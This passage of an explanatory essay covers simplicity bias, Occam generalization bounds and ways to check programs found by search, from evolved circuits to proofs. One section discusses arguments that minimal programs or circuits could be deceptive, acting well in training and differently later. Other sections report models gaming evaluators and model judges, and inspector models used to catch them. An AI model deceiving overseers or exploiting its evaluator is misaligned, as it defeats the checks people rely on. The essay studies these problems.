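The popular story about Thompson's circuit is much closer to the truth for the 2021 oscillator. The two circuits aren't directly comparable, because they had different tasks and chips, and the 2021 search ran for only 100 generations. Even on its own chip, the oscillator's frequency varied by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues were still trying to reproduce Thompson's tone circuit when they published.

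### What the count of cells leaves out

The 32 working cells of Thompson's circuit take 576 bits to specify, plus a few more to give their positions and how signals pass through the cells between them. That is about as long as a line of text. The description can be this short because the bits are settings for a physical chip, whose own properties produce part of the circuit's behavior.

A program can also rely on library code that nobody counts as part of its size, but people can copy, read and measure a library. Nobody had documented the chip property that Thompson's circuit used as a timer, and that property varies from chip to chip and with temperature.

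Chips of the same model are in effect slightly different languages, because the same 1,800 bits can mean different things on each. Translating the built-in leap-year command into plain Python took only one line. To translate Thompson's circuit, someone would have to describe its timing mechanism precisely enough to reproduce it elsewhere. Thompson and Layzell tried this in software and then in separate components. Neither attempt worked, so nobody knows how long the circuit's full description would be.

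Because the chip was fixed before the search began, the Occam bound doesn't have to count it, but the guarantee then covers only that chip under the test conditions. For a guarantee that covers other chips, each chip has to count as a separate test, so even a circuit chosen in advance would need testing on 90 randomly drawn chips to get the 5% guarantee, and Thompson's search used only one chip.

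Small circuits can still generalize well to new inputs. Gordon and Bentley describe work by Iwata and colleagues, who evolved circuits to recognize patterns and used minimum description length to favor small ones. This improved the circuits' performance on patterns outside the training set. But handling new patterns on the same hardware doesn't necessarily mean that a smaller circuit depends less on that hardware. The review also cites a study of evolved sorting circuits by Masner and colleagues, in which resistance to hardware faults first rose with size and then fell, so the smallest circuits were not the most robust.

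Some of the components in a conventional circuit keep it from depending on its surroundings. A clock and the rules for using it add components, but they let the circuit work the same way on a warm chip as on a cool one. Those components give no advantage if every test takes place on one chip at one temperature.

### Evolving on five chips at once

Thompson recognized the problem in 1996 and proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. Each circuit's score would depend on how well it did across all of the chips.

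According to Gordon and Bentley, he eventually used five chips. He listed seven things that affected the tone circuit, including temperature, power supply, manufacturing variations and position on the chip. He then evolved the final population from the first experiment further on chips kept at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

If a circuit chosen in advance works on five random chips, we can be 99% confident only that it fails on no more than 60% of chips. Thompson's five chips were more informative than a random sample because he deliberately put them in difficult conditions. But he had also used them in the search, so success on them was not a fresh test.

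A later experiment gives a better reason for confidence. Thompson and Layzell again evolved circuits under varied conditions, but also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that a circuit could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and its design behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as in hardware, which had never been true of the original tone circuit.

That is valuable because the simulator has none of a particular chip's quirks, so a circuit that works in it works because of its logic. Manufacturers guarantee that their gates will follow that logic over a stated range of conditions, provided that designers respect the timing rules. The circuit still depended on an external 6 MHz clock, but an engineer can specify that clock exactly and supply another one. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from the clock and how much from the varied conditions.

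### Thompson's case for economy

For Thompson, the main attraction of his method was that it used the chip's physics. He argued that people designing a circuit on paper have to divide it into parts, limit how the parts affect one another, and treat each part as simpler than it is. These restrictions make the design understandable but leave much of what the silicon can do unused. Evolution doesn't need them because it tests circuits on the real hardware. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, hypothesized more broadly that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits.

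Davidson reported that the tone circuit used fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. Thompson himself claimed only that it probably took up significantly less silicon, and he conceded that such claims were "always open to attack from genius designers".

Bird and Layzell make a similar case for the radio. Nobody had listed radio waves as a possible input, so the search had in effect built a new sensor. They think this could be useful in robots, and they doubt that a simulation could do the same, because its programmers have to decide beforehand what a circuit can detect. They acknowledge that such circuits don't always generalize well, and compare them to organisms specialized for an environment that hardly changes.

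A circuit that will only ever run on one chip doesn't have to work on others. Gordon and Bentley describe a project that used evolution to tune mobile phone filters individually, correcting small manufacturing differences so that the makers could use cheaper components. According to R&D World, researchers at the University of Twente used artificial evolution to configure one network of gold nanoparticles as any of 16 logic gates in less than an hour. Their method can work around defects in the material and may even make use of them.

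Thompson's circuit would fit this approach fairly well, because it needed only 100 more generations to adapt to a new region. At five seconds per test and 50 candidates per generation, that takes about seven hours. The smaller circuit might be worth that much tuning for a specialized instrument that stays in a temperature-controlled room, but a manufacturer making a million copies would probably prefer to add a clock instead of tuning each one.

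## Do neural networks learn simple functions, and are these the right ones?

The settings of Thompson's circuit left out part of what the circuit did. Neural networks usually have the opposite mismatch, because their list of weights can be very long while the function they compute is simple. A large network often has far more weights than training examples, enough to memorize them all, yet it usually does well on new examples of the same kind. The Occam bound can explain that only if the network has a description much shorter than its list of weights.

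### Many weights, few bits

A network that takes seven bits as input and outputs yes or no has only 128 possible inputs. Its behavior can therefore be recorded in full with 128 bits, even if it has a million weights that take up 32 million bits. A vast number of different weight settings produce the same 128 outputs, and most of those 32 million bits only determine which of these settings the network has.

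The same network can also hold a long solution at first and a short one later. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay on what researchers have found inside trained networks, describes a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set might contain 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Its weights showed that it now placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles.

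A table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, while `(a+b)%113` takes 72. The network had the same number of weights before and after the jump. Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the data alone can't explain why the network moved from one to the other. The essay hypothesizes that training favors simple programs.

### What random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested the idea on functions that give a yes or a no for each seven-bit input. There are 128 such inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers gave a ten-layer network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. A few simple functions came up repeatedly, whereas the same function would almost never come up twice if all were equally likely.

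To measure complexity, they wrote out a function's 128 answers in a fixed order and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts how many new patterns appear from left to right and is related to the method behind ZIP files. The question "Is this number divisible by 4?" gives 1000 repeated 32 times, which scores very low, while the results of 128 coin tosses score high. The measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which can't be computed. Other measures gave similar results.

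A function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity. Solomonoff's prior gives programs weights of the same form. Since the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a complicated function as a simple one. Without this bias, nearly every random network would compute something complicated. A slightly weaker bias would be much less useful. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 would together be about 65,000 times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

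Earlier studies had found this bias but couldn't change it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their success. Mingard and colleagues found that they could weaken the bias in networks built with an S-shaped function called tanh. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range makes complicated functions more likely. The researchers compared standard deviations of 1 and 8. They trained both types of network on 64 of the inputs until they got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64.

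The networks with the weaker bias did significantly worse on simple target functions, and both types did badly on very complicated ones. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training answers, and picking one of them at random did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Even the weakened bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the number of complicated ones.

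The researchers also separated the effect of the bias from the effect of the data. The chance that training produces a function of a given complexity should be proportional to

(chance that a random network has that complexity) × (chance that such a function fits the training data)

They measured the first factor without any training data. For the second they used (1 − e)^m, the same expression as in the Occam bound, where e is a function's error rate and m is the number of training examples. They averaged this over the five most accurate functions of each complexity. The product closely tracked the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned. This is good evidence that the bias was already present in the random networks and that gradient descent mostly preserved it.

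In another test, they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. When they picked at random among the remaining functions that fit the training data, the error grew in proportion to the limit, as the Occam bound suggests. With the strongly biased networks, raising the limit above the target's complexity had little effect on the error, because the networks' bias already favored simple functions.

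Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs also made more errors when their starting weights were larger. Those networks were too big for the full calculation, so the explanation for their errors rests on the resemblance to the seven-bit case. Mingard and colleagues showed that weakening the bias does harm, but they could not strengthen it much, so they did not show that doing so would help. The strongly biased networks typically settled on a function simpler than the target, the same mistake as `y%4==0`.

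### How far can a language model be compressed?

Nobody can list everything a language model does, so researchers look for a short code from which the model can be rebuilt and put the code's length into a version of the Occam bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) produced the first such bounds to guarantee better results than guessing, for models of various sizes, the largest with more than 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), those bounds worked only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. The 2024 paper counted each token, rather than each document, as a test and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

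The usual loss for a language model is ln(1/p), measured in nats and averaged over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Guessing among 50,000 possible tokens gives the right one a probability of 0.002%, which is a loss of about 11 nats. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case in which a model takes up three bits per parameter and has trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Its training loss is about 2 nats, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 14%. The paper's bound limits its loss on new tokens to about 1.8 nats more, or 3.8 in total, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

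Finzi and colleagues shortened the code by storing each weight with fewer digits, but the code still grows with the number of weights, even if the extra weights contain no extra information. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that records how to retrain the model instead of recording its weights. A "student" model generates many possible batches of training text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A "teacher" model, which usually trains on real data, determines which batch the student trains on, and the code records only that batch's position in the list. If the teacher and the student would write nearly the same text, one of the first batches will do, and its position takes few bits to record. Someone with the untrained student and the recorded positions can repeat the training exactly, without the teacher.

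This takes about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and less for larger models. At one bit, the formula both papers use limits the gap between training loss and loss on new tokens to about 0.7 nats. The limit is about 2.1 nats at four bits and would be more than 13 at 32 bits, which is worse than guessing. Qiu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes at the same loss, and found that the code got shorter as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold.

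The code can also reveal memorization. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the code grew so fast that the guarantee got worse after about one pass through the data.

Yang and colleagues estimate a network's description length in another way, from the excess bits of the prequential message. They prove that, for networks that fit nearly all their training data, this excess is on average an upper limit on the description length. Qiu and colleagues treat the excess as only a rough estimate, because the model can't be rebuilt from it.

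Requential coding describes the student exactly, but if the goal is to compress an existing model, the student only approximates that model. Producing the code would also take impractically long, so Qiu and colleagues calculated its length without writing it out.

The guarantees are also narrow. Finzi and colleagues explain that their bound covers new tokens that follow contexts from the training data, and that extending it to entirely new text is still an open problem. The loss measures only how well a model predicts text. If most web pages repeat a false claim, a model that repeats it will have a lower loss than one that corrects it, however short either model's description is.

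Other bounds count only a small part of the model. For models adapted to judge the quality of text, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) counts only the bits of the adaptor added to an existing model, and treats the existing model as part of the description language. As with a library that a program calls, this is valid only if the existing model doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

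### When the simplest feature is the wrong one

The seven-bit experiments had one correct answer key, and a simple function that fit half of it often came close to matching the rest. In many real data sets, several features predict the answer, and the simplest isn't the one people care about.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built a data set of pictures in which one half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other showed a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could classify every picture correctly using either half alone. The researchers trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

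The researchers then shuffled one half at a time among the test pictures. Shuffling the cars and trucks did not change the networks' answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks used only the digits, although they could have learned to use the vehicles. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

This is what Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning. Their network classified stars and moons by position instead of shape. Testing on new pictures of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the networks classify those correctly too. If the intended task was to recognize vehicles, the data set had a systematic fault, and the simpler solution relied on it.

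Relying on one simple feature also made the networks fragile. The researchers looked for a single small change that would fool one of the networks on most pictures, and over 99% of the change they found was in the digit half. A network that used both halves would have been harder to fool, because an attacker would have needed to change both halves.

In a second experiment by Shah and colleagues, the preference for simplicity hurt accuracy even on new data of the same kind. They trained networks on lists of numbers in which one number predicted the answer 95% of the time by a simple rule, roughly whether it was positive or negative. Each of the others predicted the answer perfectly, but by a more complicated rule that divided the number line into seven alternating bands. The networks got 98 to almost 100% of the training examples right but only 94 to 95% of the test examples, and shuffling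 the simple number among examples reduced their accuracy to chance. When the researchers removed that number, the same types of network learned the complicated rules and scored 100%. The first networks had apparently learned the simple rule and memorized its exceptions, much as MDL at first selects `y%4==0` with a list of corrections.

These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues hypothesize that misleading features in real data also tend to be simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on real photographs also favor simple features, using only a small part of the information in each image. The researchers then trained further networks on features that the earlier ones hadn't used. Combining all the networks gave answers that held up much better when the researchers added random noise to the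 images.

Language models learn shortcuts too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether they shared words. That rule often works, but under it "The cat chased the dog" would follow from "The dog chased the cat".

### Will more data remove a shortcut?

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that using a misleading feature can improve performance on new data from the same source. Choosing the model with the best held-out score can therefore favor one that relies on such a shortcut.

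*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) uses MDL to predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a more complicated one. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong for 5% of examples, while the intended feature takes 2,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.29 bits per example on average, so after about 6,600 examples the intended feature gives the shorter total description, and the network is predicted to switch to it. If the shortcut is right about every training example, as it was for the digits, no switch is predicted, however many examples there are.

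More data can also lead a network to learn the wrong feature. A complicated but unreliable cue may predict the training answers slightly better than the intended feature, and with enough examples, the bits it saves on the answers outnumber the extra bits needed to describe it. Kasetty and colleagues conclude that limiting the data can sometimes prevent a network from learning such cues. The year-3000 bug got into the leap-year key in the same way.

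On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts. The second experiment by Shah and colleagues fits the theory less well, because its networks kept relying on the simple number when it was present, even though they had enough examples to learn the complicated rules when it was removed. Either MDL would need more examples than these networks had before switching to the complicated rules, or gradient descent favors simple features more strongly than MDL does.

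### Could the shortest program have another aim?

A network that looks at digits instead of trucks has no plan to mislead anyone. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether the smallest program for a hard enough task might have such a plan. So far there are only arguments that it might, because nobody has found the shortest program for a task that hard and examined it.

Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, has argued that a preference for simplicity can lead to such a program. Evan Hubinger summarizes the reasoning in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, an essay he wrote under Christiano's guidance at OpenAI. For a varied enough task, a program that plans may be shorter than one that spells out what to do in each situation. A chess program that examines every line of play, for example, is far shorter than a table of the best move in every position. A planning program needs a goal,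 and many goals take fewer bits to state than the one people intended. A program with a different goal might still do the task well during training, if being selected for doing so would serve that goal. Hubinger calls such a program deceptive if it later stops doing what people wanted.

Preferring short programs gives little protection against ones that behave differently outside training. Adding nine characters, `^(y>2999)`, makes a leap-year program fail from the year 3000 on. A planning program wouldn't need an extra line for this, because it could work out from its goal when to change its behavior. It would also satisfy the Occam bound, since it would pass fresh tests of the same kind as those in training.

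Christiano also made a stranger argument about Solomonoff's prior, which gives short programs more weight however long they take to run. A short program could simulate a simple universe from its laws for billions of years. Intelligent beings might evolve there and realize that people in another universe were using Solomonoff's prior to make important predictions. If these beings controlled the part of their universe that the program reads its output from, they could correctly reproduce all the data those people had seen, and then change a later prediction to suit themselves.

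Their program would have to compete with one that simulates our universe and reads off the real data. That program needs bits to specify which of our universe's many data streams to predict. The beings could work out for themselves which streams were worth influencing, so their program might not need those bits and could end up shorter.

This argument depends on whether the honest program is shorter than the one that simulates a universe, and nobody can work that out. A difference of 20 bits would give the shorter program about a million times the weight of the other. The beings in the simulated universe would also have to want to interfere and be able to predict our data. Any approximation of Solomonoff's prior that people could run would have a limit on computing time, which would exclude a program that simulates a universe. The seven-bit networks are also very different from this case.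 They favor functions with simple lists of answers, and with ten layers they do the same small amount of computation for every input.

### Is the fastest program safer than the shortest?

A limit on computing time also suggests preferring programs that do little computation. A short program can repeat one instruction a billion times, so the shortest program for a task can be extremely slow. Christiano asked whether deception would disappear if people instead looked for minimal circuits, the smallest arrangements of logic gates that do a task. These circuits have no loops, so each gate works only once per input, and repeating an operation a billion times takes a billion sets of gates. A deceptive circuit needs some gates to check whether training is over. A circuit that simply does the task can skip that check, so it might always be smaller.

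Hubinger argues that this hope fails for at least some tasks, given two assumptions. The first is that for some collection of tasks, such as "classify this picture, given these labeled examples", the smallest circuit contains a learning algorithm. A circuit could store the solutions to a few tasks, but with enough tasks, a learning algorithm would take fewer gates. The second assumption is that for at least one task in the collection, this algorithm finds a deceptive program. That could happen because the search method that needs the least computation won't necessarily find programs that need little computation. It might well favor short programs, in which case the argument about short programs applies.

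The remaining formal step is to combine the whole collection into one large task. The smallest circuit for this task contains the learning algorithm, which on some inputs finds and runs a deceptive program. The smallest circuit for a single task can therefore behave deceptively, even though it only searches for a program that does well.

One reader pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would also work for any other property, and it doesn't require the circuit to contain a search. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general but replied that the story about learning makes the assumptions plausible. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how plausible its two assumptions are.

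Another reader doubted the first one. People use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write down a direct solution, but the smallest circuit isn't limited to what people can write. If a preference for less computation removes the check for whether training is over, it might also remove the learning algorithm and leave only its result. The reader suggested that a huge lookup table could be very fast. Hubinger answered that a table may be quick to consult, but a circuit needs gates for every entry, so a minimal circuit wouldn't contain one. For finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, for example, he would be surprised if anything beat a step-by-step search like gradient descent. The reader accepted that a table wouldn't work for unlimited inputs but still expected the best solution to consist of good direct rules, not learning.

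Neither of them could settle this by example, because nobody knows the smallest circuit for a task like image recognition. Hubinger thinks penalizing computation can't guarantee safety by itself but might still be part of a solution. He also notes that the argument about the shortest programs doesn't apply straightforwardly to real machine learning.

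## Which checks catch what length cannot?

Penalizing a program's length or computation can't guarantee that it does the intended task. But people can read short programs and may notice something that the score doesn't show, an advantage that doesn't depend on any theorem.

### Reading the program

FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, shows how useful it can be to read the programs a search finds. It groups programs that have identical scores on every test input, and within a group it more often picks shorter programs to build on (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Length therefore affects the choice only between programs that score the same.

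FunSearch looked for programs that build large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Lines that leave one side of the grid come back in on the other. In eight dimensions, four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. A computer can check this result without relying on the program that produced it. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

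Reading the code helped the mathematicians make further discoveries. Another FunSearch program built an admissible set, which is used to combine small cap sets into large ones. The mathematicians noticed that its code treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, which revealed a symmetry they hadn't known about. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which let them work in much higher dimensions. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly as C^n. The original admissible-set program raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202, so more than 80% of the improvement came after people had read the code. It would be much harder to spot a symmetry in a list of the final set's 237,984 members than in the few lines of code that generate it.

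There is much less evidence that reviewers find more faults in shorter code. Cheng and colleagues report that they readily understood all the programs from their ten searches, and they think small programs are easier to check. But this is only their impression, because they didn't count the faults that readers found or missed. A proper experiment would put the same fault into short and long versions of a program and compare how often reviewers notice it. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor the FunSearch researchers ran one.

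Some short solutions are hard to read. Hüffner's leap-year check has only three instructions, but he had to work out afterwards why it fails in the year 102,500. The full leap-year rule is longer than `y%4==0`, but a reader can compare each of its clauses with the calendar.

### The leap-year programs again

If a search used the careless checker, which tests only leap years from 1901 to 2099, all four candidates would get full marks. Here is what some further checks would eliminate.

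| Check | Candidates eliminated |
|---|---|
| More leap years from 1901–2099 | None |
| Leap years after 2099 | Table |
| Counterexamples from a correct list for 1901–2099 | `True` |
| Exactly 97 leap years from 1901 to 2300 | Table, `y%4==0`, `True` |
| Search may change only the rule's three divisors | Table |
| Second model looks for cheating | Probably the table and `True` |
| Different machines | None |
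| Proof that the program never crashes | None |
| Proof that it follows the full rule from 1901 to 2099 | `True` |
| Proof that it follows the full rule in every year | Table, `y%4==0`, `True` |
| Keep only the shortest | Table, `y%4==0`, the full rule |

Choosing the shortest is the only one of these that eliminates the correct program.

### Fresh tests and wider tests

Fresh tests of the same kind catch overfitting, and there is strong evidence that they are needed. In the experiment on shrinking evolved programs, about a third of the programs that passed every training case failed at least one fresh case. When fresh data are scarce, reproducing a solution from a short prompt can also catch some overfitting. Neither check helps when the scoring itself is at fault. For example, if a leap-year function is tested only on leap years, a program that always returns `True` will pass however many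 more leap years are added.

Tests outside the original range can show whether a solution works on other kinds of cases. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran such a test on bin packing, where a program places items of various sizes, one at a time, into as few bins as possible. They evolved a rule on problems of one size, then tested it on problems with more items. On the smallest problems, the evolved rule used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while best fit, a standard rule, used 5.81% more. On the largest, the figures were 2.47% and 4.94%, so the evolved rule's lead grew. This is good evidence that the rule works on larger problems, but little evidence of how well it would work with a different mix of item sizes.

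Somebody has to decide which years to add to the tests. Adding later leap years eliminates the table of leap years but not `y%4==0`, which is wrong only for some common years, such as 2100. A tester who knows that century years are special can test 2100 directly.

### Adding counterexamples during the search

While it is still running, a search can look for cases that its best programs get wrong and add them to the tests. The tools that Padhi and colleagues compared work this way, but they need a formal specification, which states exactly what the program must do.

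Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues (2024), in *Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, tried a version that needs only a list of correct answers. The search began with ten random cases from a training set of 100 to 250. Whenever a program passed all the cases in use, the search ran it on the rest of the training set and added a case that it failed. The variant they studied most closely also added a case that its best program failed after 50 generations without a new case.

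The researchers ran each method 100 times on each of 12 programming problems and counted a run as successful if its final program passed a set of unseen cases.

| Cases used in the search | Successful runs out of 1,200 |
|---|---|
| The same ten throughout | 315 |
| Ten, plus counterexamples | 849 |
| The full training set | 774 |

On all 12 problems, adding counterexamples worked significantly better than keeping the same ten cases. With the same maximum number of program executions, it also worked significantly better than using the full training set on five problems, and not significantly worse on any. Part of the benefit comes from running fewer tests per program, which allows more generations within that limit. The researchers also don't know whether the added cases have to be counterexamples, since random cases might work as well.

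The method can only find faults that its source of correct answers reveals. A correct list of leap years from 1901 to 2099 provides a counterexample to `True` but not to `y%4==0`. A solver with the full calendar rule could return 2100, which is divisible by 4 but is not a leap year.

### Requirements on the output

An evaluator can also check properties that every correct output must have. CacheCraft's evaluator did this once the researchers made it count the tokens each program kept. Such checks can catch an exploit without comparing the output to a known right answer.

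A common test problem for code evolution is to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, report that some programs written by a strong model scored more than ten billion by exploiting the evaluator. The researchers therefore discarded every score above 3.

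The limit of 3 never rejects a valid arrangement. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum can be at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. However, the limit would miss an exploit that scored 2.7.

A requirement can also be too weak to use alone. Any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years, and of the four candidates only the full rule satisfies this. But a search that tested nothing else could return `y%400<97`, which also gives 97 leap years in every 400. At eight characters, it is a quarter as long as the correct rule, and it is wrong for 144 of every 400 years.

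The easiest requirement to state is that a program must not crash, and all four leap-year programs meet it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that this isn't enough because a logic bug breaks an implicit rule about how the software should behave and rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect.

### Limits on what the search may edit

FunSearch prevents invalid cap sets by keeping part of the program fixed. The language model rewrites only a function that gives each point a priority. The fixed code goes through the points in order of priority and adds a point only if the collection remains a cap set. A bad priority function can therefore produce a small cap set but never an invalid one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues also found that keeping this code fixed improved the results, because the model had to write only the difficult part.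 They acknowledge that this restriction may rule out some good programs.

Such limits work only if the software enforces them, and CacheCraft's did not. They also don't prevent exploits that fit inside the part the search may edit. For example, a search that can change only the divisors a, b and c in `y%a==0 and(y%b!=0 or y%c==0)` can't produce a table of years, but it can set a and c to 1, which gives a program that accepts every year, just like `True`.

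### A second model as inspector

Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, uses a second language model, the inspector, to check whether each scored program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't build on programs the inspector rejects. The inspector was always GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a cheaper model. The researchers ran each setup twice on the circle problem.

| Model writing the programs | Programs flagged | Best valid score with inspection | Without inspection, discarding scores above 3 |
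|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

When the models could also look up earlier attempts in a database, the inspector flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs and again none of the weaker one's.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more and that inspection becomes more necessary as models improve. The first conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the inspector's judgments, and the paper doesn't report how many cheats the inspector missed or how many honest programs it rejected. The second is harder to support because, for the stronger model, discarding impossible scores gave the same best result as inspection. Inspection also uses part of the computing budget, which is probably why the weaker model did worse with it. An inspector would be more useful on a problem where nobody knows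 which scores are impossible.

Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, found serious problems with using a model as a judge. They were looking for bijections (rules that match every object in one set with exactly one in another) that would give mathematicians some insight. Some programs cheated by listing both sets and matching the objects in the order listed. The researchers told the judge to give such programs zero, reward simple, intuitive programs, and penalize convoluted ones.

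This stopped the cheat they had described, but another got through. In one problem, the rule had to exchange two measurements of a path, called area and bounce. A program calculated a path's area and then searched for another path whose bounce was the same number. It got a nearly perfect score, although a mathematician would have rejected it at once because it explains nothing. The judge's repeated scores for the same program also covered the whole possible range. Brown and colleagues recommend using models to filter out cheats instead of to assign scores, and having an expert regularly inspect the best programs.

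### Varied operating conditions

Running candidates on different machines, at different temperatures or with different software versions can reveal that they depend on one test setup. Thompson's plan to evolve circuits on several chips at once was one such check. These checks miss conditions that nobody thinks to vary and faults that are the same everywhere. For example, `True` gives the same wrong answers on every computer.

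### Proof

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, whereas the checks so far all examine a limited number of cases or rely on someone's judgment. A small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step in the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will make the model try again.

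If a computer has checked a proof that a program meets its specification, the program's length has no bearing on whether it is correct. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. People can trust the proof without reading all of it, but they do have to read the statement it proves. It helps a great deal that this statement is short: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n greater than 2.

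Proving properties of ordinary software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from fuzz tests, which run a library on many inputs to look for crashes, and turned them into proofs that cover every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives that size as 64 megabytes and notes that the proofs assume a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

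Most of these proofs show that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. That is valuable for security, but a program can meet this specification and still give the wrong answer. OpenNET also describes a more demanding proof, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

A report that a program is "verified" may mean very little. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs together with proofs. On a standard set of programming problems, the proof checker accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs stated no requirement on their output, so the checker had confirmed only such things as that the program would finish. Just 1.9% had a requirement that referred to a separately written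 specification. (Another 3.4% had some other requirement, which may have been a good one.)

The researchers' own system always requires a link to a specification, yet 11% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. This can happen when the specification is too weak. In an example from the paper, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, with a valid proof, and is shorter than one that looks for the maximum.

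A specification can also cover too few inputs. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for programs with proofs, gives an example in which a model-written specification required a number k to be less than the count of distinct items in a list, when k could also have equaled that count. A proof based on that specification would leave out the valid case where they are equal. Similarly, a correct proof can show that `y%4==0` follows the Gregorian leap-year rule for every year from 1901 to 2099, even though the program gets 2100 wrong.

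People can test a specification much as they test a program. Vempaty and colleagues describe a method that checks whether a specification accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. A wrong output such as 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would expose the weak specification for the maximum. Like other tests, this method misses any requirement that none of the examples involve.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions behind it. For some tasks, nobody knows how to write a specification. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, notes that verification requires a property to verify. Brown and colleagues could state exactly what a bijection is, but not what would make one interesting to a mathematician.
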